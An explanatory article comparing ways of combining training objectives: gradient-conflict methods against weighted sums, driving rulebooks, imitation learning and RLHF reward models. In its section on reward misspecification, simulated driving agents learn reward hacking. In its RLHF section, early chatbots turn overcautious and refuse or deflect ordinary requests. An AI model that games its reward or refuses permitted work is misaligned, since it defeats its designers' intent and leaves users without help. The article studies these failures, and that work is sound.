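A neural network in a self-driving car might label each part of a camera image as road, vehicle or pedestrian and estimate how far away it is. Each task has its own loss, but the tasks share most of the network's parameters. The usual method minimises a weighted sum of the losses. Some alternatives compute a separate gradient for each loss and combine the gradients differently at every step.

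Suppose the network has only two shared parameters. The gradient of the labelling loss is $g_1 = (7, 1)$ and the gradient of the distance loss is $g_2 = (-3, 1)$. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the labelling task favours reducing the first parameter and the distance task favours increasing it. To check for a conflict, multiply the gradients entry by entry and add the results:

$$g_1 \cdot g_2 = 7 \times (-3) + 1 \times 1 = -20$$

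A negative number means that a small step to reduce either loss would increase the other. With equal weights, each training step follows the average gradient, $(2, 1)$. The labelling loss then falls at a rate of $7 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 15$, while the distance loss rises at a rate of 5.

PCGrad, the method introduced in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. When two gradients conflict, it replaces $g_i$ with

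$$g_i' = g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\, g_j$$

where $\|g_j\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $g_j$. In the example, the labelling gradient becomes $(7,1) + 2 \times (-3,1) = (1, 3)$ and the distance gradient becomes $(-3,1) + 0.4 \times (7,1) = (-0.2, 1.4)$. Their average is $(0.4, 2.2)$, and a small step against it reduces both losses. PCGrad leaves gradients that do not conflict as they are.

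The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) follows the shortest weighted average of the gradients. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) adapted it to large neural networks. Here the shortest average is $0.3\,g_1 + 0.7\,g_2 = (0, 1)$, and following it reduces both losses at the same rate.

| Method | Direction | Fall in labelling loss | Fall in distance loss |
|---|---|---|---|
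| Equal weights | (2, 1) | 15 | −5 |
| PCGrad | (0.4, 2.2) | 5 | 1 |
| MGDA | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

If the shortest average is zero, MGDA stops, because no direction reduces every loss at once. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) calls such a point Pareto stationary. Many points can meet this condition. The one MGDA reaches depends on where training began and the path it took, so the designer doesn't choose the trade-off between the losses.

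PCGrad has a weaker theoretical basis. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that its steps do not minimise any clear quantity and that its convergence proof covers only two tasks with convex losses. With more tasks, PCGrad has to remove conflicts in a random order to work well. The paper takes this as a sign that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be the right choice.

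Each step of MGDA or PCGrad is still a step on a weighted sum. In the example, MGDA used weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and PCGrad used 0.7 and 1.5. Both methods recalculate the weights at every step, so the practical question is whether this works better than keeping them fixed.

### The 2022 tests of fixed weights

Two groups tested this in 2022 and reached similar conclusions. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues used the simplest weighted sum, with every weight set to 1. They added standard protections against overfitting, such as stopping training early, and compared the result with MGDA, PCGrad and several similar methods. The tests included a two-task image benchmark, a set of face photographs with 40 attributes to recognise, and a reinforcement learning benchmark.

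No specialised method consistently beat the plain sum. Kurin and colleagues suggest that these methods had seemed better because they reduce overfitting, which ordinary techniques can do with less computation. They also found that several earlier papers had reported results on validation data, which makes it easier to mistake overfitting for a real improvement.

In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Derrick Xin and colleagues at Google tuned the weights instead of leaving them equal. They trained networks to translate English into both French and Chinese, two tasks they expected to compete for the network's capacity. They varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which on average has the same effect as varying the weights, and plotted the resulting trade-off curve. MGDA, PCGrad and three other methods all produced results on this curve. In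 most runs, the specialised methods' weights barely changed during training, so the methods behaved much like fixed weights.

The results were worse for the specialised methods when Romanian replaced Chinese. There were about 41 million examples for French but only 610,000 for Romanian. Weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best test results in both languages at once, while the specialised methods stayed close to equal weights and did significantly worse. Xin and colleagues also trained networks to label street scenes and estimate distances, as in the example above, and fixed weights again gave the best trade-offs.

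Calculating a separate gradient for each task also takes time. With MGDA, the translation network completed 4.8 training steps per second, compared with 11.5 for a weighted sum. A network with four times as many layers, trained on a weighted sum, needed about the same computing time as MGDA, at 5.5 steps per second, and translated better into both languages than the smaller network trained with MGDA.

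However, searching for good fixed weights by trying nine settings means training nine networks, which at these speeds takes nearly four times as long as a single MGDA run. Fixed weights have the clearest advantage when designers want to see the whole trade-off curve anyway, or already know roughly which weights they need.

Hu and colleagues proved that weighted sums can miss balanced trade-offs in small linear networks. Xin and colleagues found no sign of this in much larger networks, but they could compare weighted sums only with the trade-offs that other methods reached. There may be better trade-offs that no method found.

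Xin and colleagues' most useful warning is that a new method can appear to beat an old one across many random seeds only because its step size happened to suit it. (A seed sets the random choices made in training, such as the network's starting parameters.) Researchers often try three widely spaced step sizes, such as 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and keep the best. When Xin and colleagues shifted this set up and down, the best result varied six to seven times as much as the result of one run repeated with different seeds.

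### Work since 2022

Later papers broadly agree with these findings but propose different next steps. *AutoScale* (2025) reports that weighted sums have matched or beaten more complex methods in many large experiments. It describes finding good weights with little computation as the main remaining problem and proposes a way to find them within one training run.

*PiKE* (2025) found that the gradients of different tasks often conflict in image networks and small language models, but rarely in the training of large language models. In large language models, the gradients usually either point in similar directions or are nearly at right angles. If they point in similar directions, a step for one task also helps the other, and if they are nearly at right angles, it has little effect on the other. PCGrad would change almost nothing in such a network, but it would still have to calculate every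 gradient separately.

Other researchers continue to develop methods for resolving conflicts. *GCond* (2025) adapts PCGrad to large networks by accumulating gradients before resolving conflicts between them, and compares this method with weighted sums on photographs and CT scans. *CRLoMTL* (2026) still describes efficiency as a key challenge for gradient methods. The reason, according to *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025), is that these methods have to store a gradient for each task and solve a small optimisation problem at every step.

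These studies are evidence that tuned fixed weights are a hard baseline to beat when a network learns several tasks from examples. They are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, where a system's actions determine what it experiences next, so different weights can lead it to explore different behaviour.

### Training on the wrong reward

All these methods take the losses as given. If a loss measures the wrong thing, a better way of combining gradients will only reduce the wrong loss more efficiently. For *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote nine proxy rewards by hand for four simulated environments, including one for traffic control. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. Five of the nine proxies led to reward hacking.

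The proxies were wrong in three ways. Suppose the true aim in traffic control is to combine short journeys with gentle acceleration, which reduces emissions. A *misweighted* proxy includes both but gives one too little weight. An *ontological* error uses a different quantity to represent the same idea, such as average speed instead of average journey time. An error of *scope* measures the right quantity in too few places, such as on motorways but not on side streets.

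In a task where an agent's car had to join a motorway, a higher average speed did not mean a shorter average journey time, although the two measures sound almost interchangeable. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road, because merging slowed the more numerous cars already on the motorway.

Average speed can rise even when average journey time gets longer, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten cars each have to travel a kilometre. If the tenth car merges, all ten drive at 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If it waits on the slip road, the other nine drive at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds. The average speed rises to 22.5 metres per second, counting the waiting car's speed as zero. But if the waiting car takes 640 seconds to finish, the average journey time doubles to 100 seconds.

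More capable agents often had a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones, and in some tasks the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. This makes small-scale tests unreliable. With the average-speed proxy, a small network merged normally, so a team that tested only that network might have concluded that the proxy was safe for a larger one.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple mathematical account of how optimisation magnifies such an error. It writes the reward $r$ as a mixture of true quality $q$ and an irrelevant feature $s$:

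$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)\, s$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reward matches what people want. Let $\alpha$ be 0.5. If every familiar option has an $s$ of about 0.2, the reward ranks them by quality, and the best of them, with a $q$ of 0.8, scores 0.5. A more thorough search might then discover an option with a $q$ of 0.3 and an $s$ of 0.9, which scores 0.6. The reward was a good guide until the system found an option unlike those on which people had checked it.

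One way to reduce reward hacking is to penalise a policy for departing from an existing, trusted one. The usual penalty compares the actions the two policies choose. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) tested a penalty that instead compares the situations they reach, and found that it reduced hacking more effectively. However, this penalty also discourages improvements that would lead to new situations.

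### Rulebooks

Many driving researchers have another reason to look beyond weights, because they think some objectives should simply come before others. In 2019, Censi and colleagues proposed the *rulebook*, which ranks driving rules by priority. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) defines a rulebook as a set of rules and a relation that specifies which rules outrank which. Each rule assigns a numerical score to how badly a drive breaks it.

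The ranking can be a *partial order*, which leaves some pairs of rules unranked. Suppose avoiding collisions outranks both staying in lane and keeping a metre from parked vehicles, but neither of those two rules outranks the other. A car approaching a badly parked van can follow one of three plans.

| Plan | Collision | Leaves lane | Too close to van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | No | No | Yes |
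| Move over the line | No | Yes | No |
| Swerve across the road | Yes | Yes | No |

One plan beats another if it does better on at least one rule and, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. Squeezing past beats swerving because avoiding a collision outranks keeping clear of the van. Moving over the line also beats swerving. But squeezing past and moving over the line are *incomparable*, so the rulebook ranks neither above the other.

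A partial order lets designers leave two rules unranked when they have no settled view about them, instead of inventing a weight or a rank. But the car must still choose between plans that the order leaves incomparable. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) mention this problem in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* and use a complete ranking for their own planner.

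Halder and colleagues also turn the ranking into a single number, so that the planner can use an ordinary optimiser. Suppose the planner rounds each violation to a whole number from 0 to 9 and writes the results as digits, with the most important rule first. If two plans have no collision risk, one with a lane violation of 3 and a delay of 7 scores 037, while one with a lane violation of 4 and no delay scores 040. The planner chooses the first because its score is lower, as it would under strict priority. Their method uses binary digits instead and lets the size of the rounding steps vary.

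The digits are a weighted sum with weights of 100, 10 and 1. Those weights are large enough to keep the priorities in order because rounding removes all differences smaller than 1, and the two lower digits together contribute at most 99. Rounding also keeps the planner from giving up a lot of time for a tiny gain in safety, unless the gain happens to lower the rounded violation.

### A driving agent that filters its options

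Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner recommended rulebooks in a 2024 review and have since helped build a system that learns with one. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), they and their colleagues trained a simulated car to cross junctions that have no traffic lights. Their rulebook ranked five objectives: safety (no collisions and no leaving the road), low risk (keeping clear of other vehicles), lane keeping, progress and comfort.

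The car chooses from a fixed list of actions, each a combination of a target speed and a position across the lane. A single network processes the camera and laser-scanner data, then branches into five outputs, one for each objective. For every action, each output estimates the range of possible future returns on its objective, from worst to best, instead of one average.

The car then compares the actions on one objective at a time. Suppose the outputs for low risk give these estimates for two actions. The numbers are invented and already on a common scale, and higher is better.

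| Action | Bad outcome | Typical outcome | Good outcome | Average gap from best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| Go fast | −1.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Best of the two | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | |

The bottom row shows the higher number in each column. An action's score depends on its average gap from that row, so going slowly is better by 0.23. If this difference is larger than a set tolerance, the car eliminates the worse action. Otherwise it treats the two as tied and compares them on the next objective. The car rules out going fast if the tolerance is 0.2, but at 0.4 it keeps both actions and may then choose to go fast because of progress.

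The car filters actions by each objective in turn, from safety down to comfort, and always keeps at least one. If several remain, it picks one at random. Training uses the same filter. For example, the output for progress estimates future returns on the assumption that the car will choose its next action only from those left after filtering for safety, risk and lane keeping.

The tolerance is necessary because the network's estimates are noisy and keep changing during training. Without it, two actions would almost never tie on safety. Safety would determine nearly every choice, often because of random error, and the other four objectives would hardly matter. Abouelazm and colleagues give the example of a car that, under strict priority, could stay where it is for a negligible gain in clearance. The tolerance avoids this, but someone has to set it, and its units are the spread of the network's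 estimates, which are harder to interpret than collisions or minutes.

Abouelazm and colleagues' formula reduces to a comparison of averages, although they present the comparison of whole ranges of outcomes as an important part of their method. Their reason for comparing ranges is that a single average hides the difference between a steady result and a gamble. But no action can beat the bottom row in any column, so an action's average gap is the average of that row minus the action's own average. Subtracting one action's gap from another's cancels the bottom row and leaves the difference between the two actions' averages. In the table, going slowly averages 0 and going fast averages −0.23, which gives the same difference of 0.23. An action that risked a terrible outcome would therefore tie with a steady one if their averages were equal on the common scale.

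Abouelazm and colleagues also tried two comparisons that do penalise gambles. In the densest traffic, with a tolerance of 0.4, the car crossed successfully in 46% of runs with the original comparison. This fell to 37% when the comparison subtracted a penalty for variability, and to 22% when it considered only the worst outcomes. They attribute the falls to losing information about the range of outcomes, but the original comparison discards that information too. A likelier explanation is that estimates of rare bad outcomes are noisier, or that a tolerance of 0.4 has a different effect on each comparison's scale.

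### Results and weaknesses of the comparison

Abouelazm and colleagues compared the filter with two networks trained on a weighted sum of the same objectives. One was a standard network. The other had as many outputs as the filtering network, to check whether any advantage came just from using a larger network. The tests used three junctions that were not used in training. A density of 1.0 means the junction had as many vehicles and obstacles as the simulation allowed.

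| Density | Result | Weighted sum | Weighted sum, larger network | Priority filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Success | 73.7% | 70.4% | 81.6% |
| 0.5 | Collision | 24.8% | 27.2% | 17.5% |
| 0.75 | Success | 51.3% | 53.2% | 67.9% |
| 0.75 | Collision | 47.2% | 45.1% | 31.4% |
| 1.0 | Success | 43.4% | 49.8% | 63.7% |
| 1.0 | Collision | 53.8% | 48.5% | 35.3% |

The filter did better at every density, and its lead over the standard network grew as traffic became heavier. Its results were also more consistent. But it still crashed at one in three busy junctions, which is far too often for use on roads, and the experiment did not test motorways, pedestrians or long journeys.

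The figures come from three training seeds per method. In the densest traffic, the weighted sum's success rate had a standard deviation of 17.7 percentage points. If the seeds count as independent results, the lead of 20.3 points is about twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive for so few runs. All the networks also used the same training settings, and Xin and colleagues found that settings that suit one method can put another at a disadvantage. More seeds would not reveal such a disadvantage.

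Changing the filter's tolerance mattered almost as much as replacing the weighted sum. The filter in the table used a tolerance of 0.2. With 0.4, its success rate in the densest traffic fell to 45.5%, below that of the larger weighted-sum network, although the paper describes the filter as consistently better. The researchers tried no value below 0.2, so the experiment doesn't show how tight the tolerance can be before the car starts to stall.

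They apparently did not search for better weights in the same way. The weighted sum follows a scheme from *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025), in which each level of the hierarchy counts a quarter as much as the one above. Events that end a run have a separate weight of 50, which the team set by trial and error. Arriving near the centre of the lane earns 50 points, a crash loses between 25 and 50 depending on speed, and running out of time carries no penalty.

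If we ignore the smaller per-step rewards, the indifference point for a crash at top speed is 50%, so this reward has the same fault as many of those in the earlier audits. If the 2026 baseline kept these values, a larger crash penalty might have prevented some of its collisions.

The 2025 results also show how much adding a term can improve a weighted sum. In the densest traffic, a term for risky closeness to other vehicles reduced collisions from 62.7% to 38.8% and raised successful crossings from 36.3% to 48.4%, but cars left the road in 12.8% of runs, up from none. *Balancing Progress and Safety* used a different learning algorithm, so its figures are not directly comparable with those in the table. Still, adding this term reduced collisions by more than the later change from a weighted sum to a filter did.

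Abouelazm and colleagues could reply that no search would find the right weights, because the right weights depend on the situation. The work at Torc Robotics supports them, since no single set of weights there reproduced strict priority throughout a drive. But a designer needs to know whether the filter drives better than the best fixed weights. Testing that would require a different experiment, in which researchers train cars with a range of crash penalties, plot success against collisions, and see whether the filter's results lie beyond the curve. Xin and colleagues ran a similar experiment for translation, and the apparent advantage of the specialised methods disappeared.

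The paper also tested a version that used the filter only when choosing actions, and not in training. Its success rate in the densest traffic was 61.2%, close to the full method's 63.7%. Its collision rate was slightly lower, at 33.5% compared with 35.3%, and was also lower at both other densities. The full method succeeded more often mainly because fewer of its runs ended without either an arrival or an accident. These differences are small and may be due to chance, but under the priorities set for the car, the version with fewer accidents should rank first.

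Leaving lane keeping and risk unranked relative to each other made little difference when the filter was also used in training, and the success rate was 64.2%. Without the filter in training, success fell to 50.3%. A designer who can't decide which of the two matters more may therefore lose little by leaving them unranked, provided the car is trained with the same partial ranking it will use on the road.

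### Checking priorities against people's judgements

A car can follow its ranking of driving rules perfectly even if the ranking is wrong. Chang and colleagues tested a ranking against the judgements of people who had compared pairs of drives in 92 traffic scenarios. They began with 19 rules, which can be ranked in more than $10^{35}$ ways, and sorted the rules into seven groups to make the task manageable. Safety-critical rules came first, followed by keeping to the correct part of the road, keeping a safe distance, driving predictably and taking precautions against possible dangers. Progress and comfort came last.

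The ranking agreed with people's preferences in 80.9% of pairs. A random forest, a machine learning model trained on such judgements, reached 82.3%, and another standard model reached 79.1%. Individual people typically agreed with the group's preference about 84% of the time, so the ranking came close to matching the group as well as one person would. Chang and colleagues wrote the ranking without using the data, and unlike a random forest, it shows which rule decided each comparison.

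The test left out progress and comfort, the two lowest-ranked groups, because of limitations in the data. Chang and colleagues argue that this cannot have inflated the result, since those groups would only have settled ties. But the test therefore didn't check whether people want progress ranked near the bottom. It covers only the ordering of different kinds of caution, not the conflict between caution and progress, which causes much of the trouble in driving rewards.

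People's priorities also varied with the situation. When Chang and colleagues chose the best ranking for each scenario separately, agreement rose to 86.0%. Part of this gain may come from scoring each ranking on the same judgements used to choose it, but one case suggests a real difference. In that case, several pedestrians walked close to the car, and the original ranking favoured swerving to keep a safe distance. Most people preferred the car to stay on course, apparently because the pedestrians had caused the problem, which a rule that measures only distance cannot take into account.

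The results also depended on how the researchers measured each rule. They first counted a car as on the wrong side of the road if any part of it crossed the line. When they used only the position of its centre, the preferred drive changed in 69 comparisons and agreement with people fell to 79.0%. The priorities were the same in both versions, so ranking the objectives doesn't remove the problem of choosing a proxy for each one.

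Chang and colleagues then used the rules to look for failures in two simulated drivers, a conventional program that follows a planned path and a network trained by reinforcement learning. They wrote 200 common scenarios and 27 based on collision reports filed in California. For each scenario, they used software to vary details such as the other cars' speeds and to search for versions that made the driver break important rules.

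Both drivers, a conventional program and a trained network, broke at least one rule in most runs. In common scenarios without pedestrians, the conventional program did so in 76.6% of runs and the network in 96.9%. The rules include minor ones such as staying in lane, and the testing software was searching for failures, so these are not accident rates. In scenarios based on real collisions without pedestrians, both drivers broke a rule in more than 96% of runs, but the conventional program's violations were worse on average when weighted by priority.

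The same scenario could also produce opposite failures under different settings. In one scenario, the car drove straight through a junction while an oncoming car turned left across its path. With some settings, it failed to yield and the two collided. With others, it swerved and avoided the collision, but ended up on the wrong side of the road and partly off it. The car broke three rules in each run, so a count of broken rules would treat the two as equally bad, whereas the rulebook ranks the collision as worse.

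## Experiments: learning the objective from people

Chang and colleagues used people's judgements to check a ranking of rules they had already written. Many researchers instead learn the objective itself from what people do or choose, which is the main response to the difficulty of writing one. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) expect this approach to help most where people have complex intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to formalise. For example, most passengers can tell considerate overtaking from rude overtaking, but few could write a formula for the difference.

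### Learning from recorded driving

The simplest method is imitation. The loss is $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ when a human driver took action $a$ in situation $s$, so nobody has to write a reward. But the recordings contain only situations that human drivers got into. If a car trained this way drifts 20 cm towards the kerb, where the human drivers rarely were, it has learned little about getting back, and its next error is likely to be larger. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of why leading driving models fail at simple turns, notes that errors compound in this way once the car leaves the situations in its training data.

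*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain the recorded driving. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, describes its use at Aurora, a company that makes self-driving lorries. The software proposes many possible paths, a learned function gives each a reward, and the lorry follows the path with the highest. In the usual version of the method, training adjusts the rewards $R$ to make the human drivers' paths as probable as possible under

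$$P(\text{path}) = \frac{e^{R(\text{path})}}{\sum_{\text{all paths}} e^{R}}$$

Suppose that 60% of recorded drivers who come up behind a cyclist overtake with a wide gap, 30% hang back and 10% squeeze past. If we set the reward for overtaking wide to 0, the best-fitting rewards are $\ln(0.3/0.6) = -0.69$ for hanging back and $\ln(0.1/0.6) = -1.79$ for squeezing past.

These rewards reflect how often people do something, not how bad the result is. If none of 10,000 recorded drivers hits the cyclist, the true rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, which puts the reward for a collision at about −7.6 or lower. With a reward of exactly −7.6, a car that maximised its expected reward would overtake instead of hanging back even if it had a 9% chance of hitting the cyclist. A far lower reward would fit the recordings equally well, so the recordings don't show how much risk the car should take.

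Aurora adds hand-written rules, such as never leaving the roadway, and people's comparisons of simulated drives. Bagnell argues that the rules matter most in rare events such as wrong-way traffic on a motorway, where there may be no expert driving to copy. He also argues that learning behaviour that engineers can simply design in is slow, expensive and prone to error. The article gives no measurements of how well the combination works.

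### Closeness to a recorded path

Researchers often score a driving model by the distance between its planned path and the path a human took. Suppose the human passed a parked car with a gap of 40 cm. A plan half a metre farther from the parked car and a plan half a metre closer have the same error, but the closer one hits it. A model that just continues the car's current motion also gets a low error in most traffic. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which a small network given only the car's own motion matched the best models on this measure.

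Wang and colleagues compared the path errors of seven models with their driving scores in *closed-loop* simulation, where a model's actions affect its next inputs. The rank correlation was −0.36. It would be −1 if lower path error always meant a higher driving score, but with only seven models, −0.36 can easily arise by chance. UniAD had the lowest path error but the second-lowest driving score, 37.7. Hydra-NeXt had the highest driving score, 65.9, with a larger path error.

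Another measure checks each planned path for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress. Its rank correlation with the driving score was 0.90 across eight models. But the driving score has its own trade-offs. It multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor for each fault, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for driving too slowly. Under one of the two scoring protocols, the 0.7 factor applies every time the car is too slow. Driving too slowly twice therefore multiplies the score by 0.49, which lowers it slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does.

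### Adding practice and a safety reward

In 2022, researchers at Waymo and Google tested whether a simple reward could make up for what imitation lacks. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and trained a policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

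The first term is the discounted return in simulation and the second is imitation. The reward $R$ covered only closeness to other road users and to the edge of the road, so the policy had to learn everything else by imitation. The table shows results for policies trained on the hardest tenth of the scenes. A failure means that the vehicle collided or left the road within a ten-second scene.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance compared with the human |
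|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recordings | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Safety reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| Imitation and safety reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

In the hardest scenes, the combination had 38% fewer failures than the next best method. Across all scenes, it did no better than imitation with practice and covered less distance. Its reward did not include progress, and adding a small reward for progress made the car go considerably further with little loss of safety. Lu and colleagues still had to choose $\lambda$ and the size of that reward by trial and error.

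The other vehicles in the simulation replayed their recorded movements and could not react to the car. In a sample of 40 failures of the combined method, 15 were collisions in which a replayed vehicle hit the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been. Imitation with practice had 6 such collisions out of 40 failures. Some of the combined method's failures may therefore come from the simulator.

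More recent work has concentrated on correcting a car in the situations its own driving leads to. According to *OPTED* (2026), this approach is appealing because reinforcement learning typically needs orders of magnitude more practice than learning from labelled corrections, and every step of practice requires the simulator to render computationally demanding sensor data.

In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model. They ran it in simulations reconstructed from real streets, and a program with access to the map worked out a path back whenever the car strayed. The original model scored zero in 247 of 433 test scenes, mostly by leaving the road or the route. Training on human recordings reduced this to 91, partly because the new version, unlike the original, could follow a route. Closed-loop training reduced it to 35.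 The team used these 433 scenes to choose among versions, so 35 is probably optimistic, but an entry trained by the same method came third in a competition with hidden test scenes.

The system learned to steer from corrections, but it did not learn to slow down from them. To slow the car, Gao and colleagues used openpilot's existing estimate of the vehicle ahead and a rule-based speed limit. Much of the system's safety came from that limit. Without it, the number of failed scenes rose from 35 to 103, and at-fault collisions with something in front rose from 15 to 76.

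Two other studies suggest that copying more human driving helps less than learning from what went wrong. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) trained a self-driving system on recordings of people taking over from it. The system completed 70.9% of difficult simulated scenarios before this training, 75.3% after copying the takeovers directly, and 81.6% after training on improved versions of them. In *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), further imitation gave almost no improvement, while adding a learned signal of collision risk raised the driving score by 14%.

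Designers can still leave out an objective. The planner in *AXE* (2026) chooses among paths clustered from recorded driving, using scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and resembling the human driver. The training labels do not include the state of traffic lights, so the planner can run a red light even though it learned partly from human driving. Caution and progress also still conflict. In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026), removing the term for progress made the car travel a much shorter distance and crash less often, even per kilometre.

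### Learning a reward from choices

Chatbot developers usually show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the chatbot then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, set out the standard formula, which comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If two answers have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater chooses A is

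$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The probability of all the choices together is a product, one factor for each comparison. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into something to minimise. Each comparison then contributes

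$$\ell = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

This equals $\log(1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})})$, the same log-loss used to train the politics classifier, with the difference between two rewards in place of the classifier's score.

Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. The model predicts that 73% of raters will choose A. If a rater chooses A, the loss is 0.31, and gradient descent widens the gap slightly. If the rater chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and gradient descent narrows the gap more strongly. If three-quarters of raters choose A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, which gives a predicted share of 75%. Adding 100 to both rewards leaves the prediction and the loss unchanged, so only the difference between rewards matters.

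The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the KL divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's answers. If the new model gives an answer 20% of the time and the original gave it 5% of the time, the logarithm is 1.39. With $\beta = 0.1$, that answer loses 0.14 points of reward.

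### Helpful and harmless answers

Bai and colleagues collected two kinds of comparison between chatbot answers. In one task, people asked the chatbot for help and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke it into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other, while a model trained on a mixture did well on both.

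At an early stage, many chatbots trained with these rewards became too cautious, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. According to Bai and colleagues, this happened because refusing is easy to learn and gets a nearly perfect score for harmlessness, while being helpful takes skill. The raters had also picked only the worse answer, so the data contained little about how to decline well, for example by explaining why a request is dangerous.

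Training on more helpfulness prompts, which amounts to raising the weight on helpfulness, partly solved the problem. The diagnosis is based on reward-model scores, so it doesn't show how often the chatbots refused harmless requests.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, measured the same conflict in reward models trained on Anthropic's comparisons. They checked whether each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

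| Comparisons used in training | Prefers the harmful answer | Identifies the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness did no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The combined model still ranked the harmful answer higher a quarter of the time, because the harmful answer is often the more "helpful" one.

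Dai and colleagues had raters label each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and then rank pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels, with positive costs for harmful answers and negative costs for safe ones. They then trained the language model to maximise the average reward subject to a limit on the average cost, using an adjustable Lagrange multiplier.

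After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on a test set had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the answers more helpful. The limit on cost wasn't the only cause, because each round used new data and the later rounds added prompts from people who had tried to get harmful answers from the previous version. Raters also agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5% of the time) than when they gave one overall preference (61.7%).

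Dai and colleagues compared the method with weighted sums, using seven weights on cost from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did best, but GPT-4, used as the judge, still rated the answers from the method with a limit better. Where the trade-off curve has no dents, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier should give the same result. The advantage may therefore come from gaps between the seven weights, or from changes in the multiplier during training.

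A limit on average cost still allows individual harmful answers, just as a limit on a car's average risk allows individual breaches. Dai and colleagues limited the average because a limit on every answer is hard to enforce in reinforcement learning, and they added an adjustable margin to tighten the average limit.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several successors. HC-RLHF (2025) requires the limit to hold with high confidence, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of their average. The paper's own method leaves the trained model unchanged and makes the trade-off while the model generates an answer.

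### Written principles and rubrics

Developers can also write down principles for a good answer and have a language model compare answers against them. *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, did this for harmlessness but still used human comparisons to train for helpfulness.

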